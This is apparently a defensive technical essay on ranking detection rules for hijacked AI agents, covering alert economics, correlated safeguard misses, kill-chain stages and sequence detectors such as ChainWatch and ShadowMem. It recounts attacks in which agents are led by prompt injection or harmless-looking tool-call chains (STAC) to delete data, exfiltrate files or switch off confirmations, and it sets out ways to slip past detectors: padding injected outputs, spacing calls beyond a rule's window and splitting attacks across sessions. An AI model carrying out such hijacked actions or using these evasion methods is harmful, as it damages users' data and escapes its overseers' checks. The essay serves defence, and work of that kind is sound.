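The number of attacks caught is the total number of attacks multiplied by reach and recall. The number of alerts is the number of attacks caught divided by precision.

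A detection rule pays for itself only if its precision is higher than the cost of investigating an alert divided by the harm averted by catching an attack. If an alert costs $10 to investigate and catching an attack saves $1,000, precision has to be above 1%. Recall doesn't affect this threshold, but it affects how much the company gains from a rule that passes it.

A company will have to guess some of these numbers, especially how many attacks it faces. Rough guesses can still show which of two rules is better, and how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer.

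### An invented example with two rules

Suppose a company handles a million agent sessions in a week, and 100 of them are attacks. It can build one of two rules. An input filter, which reads everything that enters the context window, catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. A check on outgoing data catches 60% of attacks but flags 0.01% of harmless sessions.

All 100 attacks pass through both stages. Either rule pauses the session until an analyst reviews the alert, which takes ten minutes and costs $10.

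| | Input filter | Check on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 60 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Analyst time | 1,682 hours | 27 hours |
| Value if each attack caught saves $1,000 | −$10,890 | $58,400 |
| Value if each attack caught saves $10,000 | $799,110 | $598,400 |

The filter loses money if each attack caught saves less than about $3,300, the point at which the two rules are equally valuable. Above that, catching 30 more attacks is worth more than the time wasted on nearly 10,000 false alerts.

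However, investigating every alert from the filter would take 42 full-time analysts. A company with two analysts could investigate 480 alerts a week. If they picked alerts from the filter at random, they would find about four attacks. They could investigate every alert from the outgoing check in less than half their time and find 60 attacks. They would find more attacks with the filter if its scores showed which alerts to read first, but they would still leave most of its alerts unread.

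The company could instead let the filter block sessions automatically. This would save the analysts' time but interrupt 9,999 legitimate sessions. Shire and Kim point out that such a mistake is final, because the blocked text never reaches the model. When a model wrongly refuses a request, the user can sometimes rephrase it and get an answer.

### Why rare attacks lead to mostly false alerts

The input filter correctly passes 99% of harmless sessions, yet 99% of its alerts are false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result is called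 the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then applied the argument to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. The table shows how many alarms would be real with different detectors.

| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
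| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 2% |

An alarm is almost as reliable when the detector misses 30% of intrusions, but a higher false-alarm rate makes it much less reliable. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. There were no such experiments in computer security at the time.

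The figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption, and the rate for AI agents is also unknown. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) expect successful hijacks to be a small share of sessions. But in the 11 detector studies they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the studies varied that share.

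Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on recorded agent sessions. One of them scored a random attack higher than a random harmless session 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, and if 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% would be.

Precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% with ordinary sessions and 3.9% with sessions designed to resemble attacks. A company therefore can't rely on a precision figure from someone else's test, even if its attack rate is the same.

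The false-positive rate must also refer to the right unit. Liu's 1% threshold applied to single tool outputs, but an agent may read 20 in one session. If each output had an independent 1% chance of a false alert, about 18% of harmless sessions of that length would have at least one false alert. The filter in the invented example has a 1% rate per session, which is much harder to achieve.

The outgoing check in the example is precise because of the numbers chosen for it, not because it comes late in the attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for data theft through an agent's memory. In a follow-up test where agents did harmless work, such as looking up a deadline and emailing it to the team, the detector raised an alert whenever an agent recalled something from memory and then sent an email. The theft involves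 the same two steps and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector was designed to ignore.

### Whether several detectors miss the same attacks

Three detectors with 60% recall each would together catch 94% of attacks if their misses were independent. Each would miss 40%, so all three would miss 40% × 40% × 40%, or 6.4%. If all three missed the same attacks, they would together catch only 60%, the same as one detector alone.

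*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this with 560 dangerous agent actions, such as deleting a database, that a safeguard should have blocked. It compared a set of 174 text patterns with four language models acting as judges.

| Safeguards combined | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
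| Text patterns and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two models missed the same actions nearly five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. The patterns had slightly lower recall than either model, but they were a better addition to either one than the other model was, because they missed different actions.

Yang also found that improving one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the share of dangerous actions that the patterns missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But they caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed. (The percentages also count an action as missed if the safeguard only referred it to a human.)

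These results come from written test cases, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The patterns missed 52.9% of a set of cases from areas they weren't designed for.

Detectors with different designs may still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for any detector. Yang estimates that shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap between the models' misses, depending on how it is measured. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar problem with jailbreak defences. Two detectors that read the same model's internal activity tended to fail on the same attacks, but hardly more than the paper's baseline predicted. Their shared design therefore seemed to explain little of the overlap.

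The value of an additional rule depends on which attacks the existing rules miss. In the invented example, the two rules together catch 96 attacks if their misses are independent. A company that already has the outgoing check would catch 36 more attacks by adding the filter, with about 280 extra alerts for each additional attack caught. A company that already has the filter would catch only six more by adding the outgoing check. If the misses are not independent, neither company can work out these gains from separate tests of each rule.

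### Where to break the chain

According to NVIDIA, stopping reconnaissance keeps attackers from learning what they need for a precise attack, and stopping the hijack stage protects everything further along, even if malicious content has already entered the system.

An early alert leaves the most time to respond, but catching an attack early may avert less harm than it seems, because many injections fail even when nothing detects them. Khodayari and colleagues found this with injections on public web pages.

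Suppose that only 10 of the 100 attacks in the invented example would succeed, each causing $10,000 of harm. The filter would still catch 90 attacks, but each catch would save only $1,000 on average, so the filter would lose $10,890. Only the 10 successful attacks would reach the outgoing check, which would catch six of them, for a value of $58,940.

Reconnaissance also has limited reach, because some attackers never probe the victim's system. The hijack stage has full reach among prompt-based attacks, but it leaves no distinctive trace, so good recall and precision are hard to achieve.

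Schneier and colleagues argue that current language models can't be made immune to prompt injection, so defenders should assume that attackers will get in and try to stop them afterwards. They advise limiting privilege escalation and reconnaissance, preventing persistence, disrupting command and control, and restricting what the agent can do.

The assumption about entry is reasonable, but it doesn't show which later stage should rank first. C2 and reconnaissance are so rare among the 36 attacks that rules for those stages would catch few attacks. A rule at the final stage can catch attacks that entered in different ways, provided it acts before the harm is done.

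A rule that holds a risky tool call, such as a payment to a new account, averts more harm than one that reads the logs afterwards, even if their recall and precision are the same. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on finished sessions, so an alert could help a company investigate a theft but not prevent it.

### Starting with the most common techniques

For ordinary intrusions, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* ranks techniques by how common they are, whether they are choke points, and how readily defenders can act on them. A choke point is a technique that many different attacks have to use. Microsoft describes the method as a way to decide where to focus detection resources.

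The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also looked for rules that cover several common techniques at once. Of the 15 techniques the Center observed most often, MITRE's detection rule for a quick series of suspicious commands covers six, one for suspicious command arguments covers three, and one for remote PowerShell sessions covers two. The Center considers these three rules the best return on investment, but the counts don't include how many false alerts each rule would produce.

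MITRE (2026) applied similar reasoning to the agent OpenClaw in February 2026, using four cases:

| Case | What researchers found or demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Exposed controls, January 25 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet. A researcher could read stored passwords and, by chatting with the agent, take full control of the isolated environment where it ran. |
| Poisoned add-on, January 26 | An add-on in a public registry contained a hidden prompt that could run code on the user's computer. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. |
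| Malicious link, February 1 | One click let a web page change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmations and run commands on the computer. |
| Remote control, February 3 | A web page tricked the agent into running a script, which added lasting instructions to its future prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a server. |

The common techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques MITRE identified "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". MITRE argues that focusing on frequent techniques helps defenders prioritise the most likely vulnerabilities, and it uses maturity as a rough guide to how likely an attack is in practice.

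Four cases are too few to show what is common among criminals, particularly since all four came from researchers. The maturity ratings don't help much either, because most of the techniques are rated "demonstrated".

Defenders also have to compare how often a technique appears in attacks with how often it appears in normal use. Almost every attack on an agent uses its tools, but so does almost every legitimate session. An alert on every tool call would have excellent recall but almost no precision. Tool use may well be a choke point, but a practical rule there would have to be narrower, such as an alert on payments to new accounts.

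### Prevention in the stage models

Much of the advice attached to the stage models concerns prevention, not detection. NVIDIA lists 27 measures under the heading "defensive priorities", but only three are explicitly about monitoring:

| Stage | Measures | What NVIDIA advises monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | 4 | Unusual inputs and access patterns |
| Poison | 4 | Spikes in incoming data, unusual content and very frequent contributions |
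| Hijack | 4 | – |
| Persist | 5 | – |
| Iterate/pivot | 5 | Departures from the expected task, and unusual access or privileges |
| Impact | 5 | – |

Some of the other measures could also raise alerts. For example, software that checks each tool call against the user's request could notify an analyst when it blocks a call. But NVIDIA doesn't rank the 27 measures or estimate how well any of them would detect an attack.

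In their promptware paper, Schneier and colleagues review 21 kinds of defence and find none for reconnaissance, three each for C2 and lateral movement, and seven for the final stage. Only three of the 21 mainly detect attacks: searching for self-copying text, canary tokens, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The table compares the ratings of these three with those of the two defences they classify purely as prevention.

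| Defence | Main purpose | Effect on usability | Effort to deploy | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for self-copying text | Detection | Low | Low | High |
| Canary tokens | Detection | Low | Low | Low |
| Behaviour monitoring | Detection | Low | High | Medium |
| Separate handling of instructions and data | Prevention | High | High | Medium |
| Running actions in an isolated environment | Prevention | High | High | Low |

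These ratings give detection a low cost, but the criteria leave out the time analysts spend on false alerts, which could be the largest cost of behaviour monitoring.

Prevention by design means building the agent so that an injection can't cause certain kinds of harm, even if no detector recognises it. In one design, a model plans all the steps from the user's request before it reads any outside content. If the employee asked only to compare the invoice with the contract, the plan wouldn't include sending an email, and instructions in the invoice couldn't add that step.

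However, the employee's original request did ask the agent to email the supplier, so the plan would have to include an email, and the invoice might still influence the address or the message. Schneier and colleagues note that this design stops an injection from calling new tools but not from changing the details of a planned call. A list of approved addresses could prevent some of these changes.

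NVIDIA suggests redesigning the application in its forum example to process forum posts and internal documents in separate requests to the model. A malicious post could still take over its own request, but that request would contain no internal documents to steal.

Where a design like this is practical, it should usually come before a detection rule, because it doesn't depend on an analyst reading an alert in time. However, it limits the work the agent can do. Schneier and colleagues conclude that all the preventive measures they reviewed significantly reduce usability.

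Successful prevention also makes the remaining attacks harder to find. If a better design stopped 90 of the 100 attacks in the original example, the outgoing check would catch six attacks and still raise 100 false alerts. Its precision would drop from 37.5% to 6%, although the company would be much safer.

### When no mitigation exists

MITRE's OpenClaw report lists mitigations for most of the techniques it found, but marks changes to an agent's configuration as "still under investigation". PromptRiskDB, a website that catalogues ATLAS techniques, also lists no defence for this technique, though its data may be out of date.

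A technique isn't a detection priority just because it has no mitigation. Chu sorted research on agent security into 28 categories, according to the part of the system under attack and how long the attack takes. Seven categories had no published defence, but only three of those contained documented attacks. A company that tried to cover every category without a defence could spend money on attacks that nobody has documented. Reconnaissance by an injected prompt similarly has no mitigation but is rare.

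Configuration changes have a better claim. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* explains that a change can outlast a single agent, affect every agent that shares the settings, and turn off controls that require human approval. The other criteria give mixed results:

- Reach is uncertain. The malicious link clearly involved a configuration change, and the remote-control case arguably did, since it altered the agent's future prompts. Many attacks need neither.
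- Recall could be high if the company records every change. Watching only for direct edits to the file might miss changes made through the agent's own control software.
- Precision could be good in an office where settings rarely change, but worse among developers who adjust them every day.
- The harm averted varies. MITRE says the malicious link takes only milliseconds to complete the attack, so an alert would come too late unless the software held the change. In the remote-control case, an alert could still stop later commands.
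- The cost per alert should be low, because an analyst can compare the new settings with the old ones.

A company whose agents have stable settings should therefore give this rule a high priority. Prevention is still possible despite the missing entry in MITRE's table. Requiring approval before an agent edits settings files, as Rehberger advises, would stop some of these changes, and a company could make the files read-only for agents that never need to edit them. An alert would then matter most for agents that do need to edit them and for changes that bypass the restriction.

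## Detecting a sequence of steps instead of a single event

A rule for detecting configuration changes needs only one event, but in some attacks no single event would justify an alert. Suppose a bank's AI agent checks a customer's balance, lists the saved payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. Customers ask for each of these actions every day, but together they could be a theft. A sequence detector scores the actions together, in the hope that several weak signs add up to one reliable alert.

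### How often harmless-looking chains succeed

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such chains work against agents. In one example, the attacker asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

The attacker here is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account. The researchers used language models to build and run 483 attacks:

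1. Plan a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last one does harm.
2. Run each call in a simulated environment, and repair any that fail.
3. Write innocent-sounding requests for every call except the last, which gives a conversation in which the agent has apparently already complied.
4. Give this conversation to the agent under test, and try up to three times to get it to make the last call.

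Across eight models, an average of 80.0% of the attacks succeeded on the first try and 91.2% by the third. The agents rarely refused.

However, the agents under test never carried out the earlier steps. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to an account could fake a history of those steps. In a comparison on 390 cases, a single request for the same harmful goal, without the history, succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full chain, so the agent would usually have done the harm without the chain. On real MCP tools, where the attacker didn't know in advance what the environment contained, the chains succeeded 35.5% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

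Li and colleagues also told an agent running on GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. This cut first-try success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but it was back up to 86.7% by the third try. They did not test a separate monitor that reads the whole sequence.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one session in about 10,000 is an attack, so the odds are 1 to 10,000 before the agent does anything. Suppose also that each call is three times likelier in an attack than in harmless work. Each call then multiplies the odds by three:

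Odds of attack after n calls = (1 ÷ 10,000) × 3ⁿ

| Calls so far | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 10,000 | 40% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 10,000 | 98% |

Four suspicious calls, as in the bank example, are still very weak evidence, but eight might justify an analyst's time. Harmless-looking calls weaken the evidence, and one that is three times more likely in harmless work than in an attack cancels out one suspicious call.

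The multiplication is valid only if the calls are independent, meaning that one call doesn't make another more likely, either within attacks or within harmless sessions. Real calls often aren't independent. An agent that adds a payee will usually transfer money next, whether the customer is paying a plumber or a thief is emptying the account. If the first call in the bank example made the other three certain in both cases, all four together would be no stronger evidence of an attack than the first alone. The probability of attack would then be 0.03%, but a detector that assumed independence would put it at 0.8%.

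### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) takes some of this dependence into account. It infers something that nobody can observe directly, such as the stage of an attack, from a series of events that a log does record, such as tool calls. The possible stages are the model's hidden states. The model also needs three sets of probabilities:

- Starting probabilities: how likely each state is at the first call.
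- Transition probabilities: how likely each state is to follow another.
- Emission probabilities: how likely each kind of call is in each state.

A small invented example has two states, harmless and attack. One session in 100 starts as an attack. At each later call, a harmless session has a 1% chance of becoming an attack, for instance because the agent has read a poisoned web page. An attack, once begun, continues. The emission probabilities are:

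| State | Read data | Change data | Send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Attack | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The forward recursion keeps a running score for each state, which is the probability of observing all the calls so far and being in that state now. For the first call, the score is the starting probability times the emission probability. After that:

New score for a state = (sum over all states of old score × probability of moving to this state) × probability of the new call in this state

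Suppose the agent reads data, changes some of it, and then sends some out. After the second call, the attack score is (0.792 × 0.01 + 0.003 × 1) × 0.4, or about 0.0044. The probability of attack is the attack score divided by the sum of both scores.

| Call | Harmless score | Attack score | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.7920 | 0.0030 | 0.4% |
| Change | 0.1176 | 0.0044 | 3.6% |
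| Send | 0.0058 | 0.0017 | 22% |

If the third call had been another read, the probability would have fallen to 1.8%.

An HMM still assumes that, within a given state, each call is independent of the calls before it. Its output also depends on its probabilities, which are usually estimated from recorded sequences by Baum–Welch training. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (2026) uses this method to model long intrusions into ordinary networks, but recordings of attacks on agents are scarce.

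### The ChainWatch design

Narayan and colleagues designed ChainWatch around a hidden Markov model whose six hidden states are the stages of their MCP kill chain. They have not built or tested it. The transition probabilities have no values yet, and for the evaluation they traced five attacks through the design on paper, using feature values they chose themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists ChainWatch among learned monitors without mentioning that it is untested and unbuilt, so a reader could take it for a working system.

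ChainWatch would turn each tool call into 20 numbers:

| Group | Numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 5 | Reading, writing, executing, using the network or changing settings |
| Sensitivity | 1 | How dangerous the parameters look, with passwords scoring higher than file paths |
| Data flow | 4 | Whether the call reads internal data, writes to the outside, reuses earlier output or crosses between servers |
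| Timing | 3 | The time since the last call, the rate of calls and the age of the session |
| Output | 7 | Signs such as instructions in the tool's output or a changed tool definition |

The HMM would use these numbers to give each call a stage, and five rules would check the stages of the last ten calls:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance directly followed by access to sensitive data | Warning |
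| Sensitive data moving while the agent uses two or more servers | Warning |
| A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| A read at a "high" stage, followed within five calls by a network call that carries the data | Critical alert, and the software blocks the call |
| A change of settings at stage 4 or later | Critical alert, and the software blocks the call |

A warning goes to a person for review and doesn't stop the call.

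All six states are stages of an attack. Unlike the two-state example above, the model has no state for harmless work, so it can estimate which stage a session has reached but not whether the session is an attack. The closest is the trust-building stage, which consists of harmless calls, but the model treats those calls as preparation for an attack. The rules alone therefore have to separate attacks from ordinary sessions.

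### Two ChainWatch scenarios checked against its rules

The table applies the rules to the stages that Narayan and colleagues assigned in two of their scenarios.

| Scenario | Call | Stage | What the rules give | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Check balance | 1 | – | – |
| Bank | List payees | 2 | – | – |
| Bank | Add payee | 4 | Warning for a stage jump | Warning for a stage jump |
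| Bank | Transfer money | 6 | Warning for a stage jump | Critical alert for a read followed by a network call |
| WhatsApp | Send a message | 2 | – | – |
| WhatsApp | Get a random fact | 2 | – | – |
| WhatsApp | Get a fact after the tool's definition has changed | 3 | – | – |
| WhatsApp | Redirect all messages | 6 | Warning for a stage jump | Critical alert for a stage jump |

In the WhatsApp case, the paper applies only its rule for stage jumps, which gives a warning, but it reports a critical alert. Under the rules as written, the messages would go to the attacker while the warning was still unread.

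The bank case has a similar problem. The critical rule requires a read at a high stage, but the agent's only reads are at stages 1 and 2. The paper doesn't define "high", and counting stage 2 as high would make the rule apply to much ordinary work. If stage 2 isn't counted, ChainWatch would send two warnings and let the transfer go through. The critical rule does fit two of the other scenarios, in which an agent reads private files or passwords at stage 4 and then sends them out.

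A simpler rule would do better than an HMM in the WhatsApp case. The attack depends on a tool definition that changed after the user approved it, and ChainWatch already records such changes as one of its 20 numbers. Software that compared each definition with the approved version could block the tool at the third call.

### Error rates of detectors that researchers have tested

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a language model trained to find attacks in logs of agent activity. The model scored 74.3% on a 70-question security quiz. Del Rosario then gave it 30 logs, half of them malicious, and asked it to label each one benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 9 of the 15 attacks malicious, but also 10 of the 15 harmless logs. It labelled the other 11 logs suspicious and none benign, so if "suspicious" counted as an alert, it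 would have flagged all 30.

Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business activity is harmless, and giving it examples, changed none of the results. Thirty logs are too few for a precise error rate, but they do show that a model that knows about attacks can still fail to distinguish them from harmless activity.

Narayan and colleagues plan to test ChainWatch on *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 245 attacks on tasks involving real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded between 29.8% and 48.2% of the time, depending on which of 13 models ran the agent. These rates measure how well the models resist attacks, not a detector's recall or precision. The benchmark also comes without recorded sessions for training, as Zavrak (2026) points out in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*.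 A team could record its own sessions by running the tasks, but each task contains only one attack from the benchmark's list, so the benchmark is a poor test of long chains.

The table compares detectors tested on whole sessions or on the agent's actions so far. The last column follows from the two before it for Del Rosario, Zavrak and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*.

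| Detector | Test data | Recall | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rosario: trained language model | 30 logs | 60.0% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| Zavrak: decision trees | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
| Zavrak: decision trees | ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 4.6% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: sequence model | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: AlignmentCheck | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
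| Abbasi and colleagues: AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Wang and colleagues: ShadowMem | STAC attacks | 91.7% | 5.6% | 25% |

AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the newest step pursues an aim that didn't come from the user. The results above came from running it on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same prompt and model flagged eight times as many harmless sessions in one test as in the other.

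Wang and colleagues' detector, ShadowMem, is the closest to what ChainWatch is meant to do. A small language model keeps a running summary of security-relevant facts and checks every tool call against it before the call runs. In one case, an agent found a confidential strategy document, looked up an outside contact and prepared to email the document. ShadowMem allowed the search and the lookup but blocked the email. On average, it caught attacks at almost exactly the harmful step, which is early enough to block a call but gives an analyst no advance notice.

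Before training, ShadowMem blocked every harmless task. After training, it let 94.4% through, which appears to mean 17 of 18, since the other 70 harmless tasks were used for training. One false alarm in 18 tasks could come from a true rate of 1% or 20%. The same method also produced the training and test attacks, so recall may be lower against a different attacker. However, Wang and colleagues did test attackers who knew the design and tried to deceive the summary and the check, and at most 12.5% of those attacks succeeded.

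### Whether the order of the calls helps

A detector can read a whole session and still ignore the order of its calls. Zavrak's decision trees, which used averages and maximums over all the calls, ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the best model that had information about which calls followed or fed into each other. The result depended on the content of the calls, and the figure fell to 64.0% when the detector had only the tool names, the length of the responses and a code for the parameters. All the RAS-Eval attacks ran on one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the detectors may have relied partly on recognising that model's style.

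*Trajectory Guard* (2026) found the opposite problem with averages, which hid a few abnormal steps among the normal ones. Abbasi and colleagues also got better results from a model that read the tool calls in order than from one that mainly counted them. At a 2% attack rate, the model that read them in order had a precision of 23.8%, compared with 7.6% for the other.

The sequence model's advantage over the simpler model depended on familiar tools. When the researchers hid all the tool names, it flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions instead of 4.5%, and it was worse than the simpler model at ranking sessions. It did no better than chance on sessions from a different benchmark. An attacker could also exploit its reliance on the length of tool outputs. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected output in each attack cut the model's recall from 68.2% to zero, although Abbasi and colleagues didn't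 check whether the longer injections would still work on an agent.

### Legitimate work with the same steps

A customer who pays a new plumber produces the same four calls as the bank thief, so ChainWatch would assign the same stages and send the same warnings. The two cases differ in who owns the new account and whether the customer asked for the payment, but the sequence shows neither.

Del Rosario's false alarms show how common such overlaps are. The detector flagged a routine report as data theft when an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it. It also flagged an ordinary software release as privilege escalation when an agent copied code, tested it and installed it on a trial server.

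Comparing the calls with the user's request, as AlignmentCheck does, helps if the agent has read instructions from an attacker who is not the user. It helps much less against STAC attacks, where the attacker makes the requests. In those cases, the software could ask for separate confirmation of a destructive or irreversible call, as Li and colleagues also suggest. Someone other than the attacker would have to give that confirmation.

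### Attacks that skip stages

An HMM can handle a skipped stage if the transition probability for that jump isn't zero. ChainWatch would treat jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, yet two of its scenarios contain a jump of three. Its HMM might then assign the call after the jump to an intermediate stage, which would weaken the evidence for the rule on stage jumps.

Short attacks are harder to detect because they leave less evidence to combine. With the earlier numbers, two suspicious calls raise the probability of attack to only 0.09%. But one strong sign can outweigh a long series of weak ones. A single event that is 6,561 times more likely in an attack raises the probability as much as eight calls that are each three times more likely. EchoLeak leaked the data in one answer, so there was almost no sequence to detect, but the address of the image in that answer was a strong sign by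 itself.

An attacker can also make a short sequence longer. ChainWatch's rule for stolen data applies only if the network call comes within five calls of the read, so five harmless calls in between would avoid it. Narayan and colleagues assume attackers don't know these settings, but their paper publishes the default values.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

In the earlier example, if an attacker makes eight suspicious calls in one session, the detector's estimated probability of an attack reaches 40%. If the attacker makes four calls on Monday and four on Tuesday, and the detector starts over on Tuesday, the estimate never gets above 0.8%.

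Attacks through an agent's memory naturally divide in this way. In ZombAI, ChatGPT saved the attacker's instruction in one conversation and acted on it in later ones. A ten-call window in a later conversation would not include the moment ChatGPT saved the instruction. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the attacks that ShadowMem is meant to stop.

Two recent designs focus on the stored material instead. *ExpGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of notes an agent has kept from earlier tasks and repairs risky ones before they enter the context window. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to trace a suspicious change in an agent's behaviour to the memory that caused it, so an analyst would also know what to delete.

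A company could carry suspicion over from one session to the next, but a detector that wrongly treats related calls as independent would then accumulate false evidence against the company's busiest users. More narrowly, the company could link each memory entry to the session in which the agent wrote it. If the agent had just read a stranger's web page when it saved the entry, a detector could treat any later session that loads the entry with more suspicion. The company would have to keep the record of the first session for as long as it keeps the memory entry.
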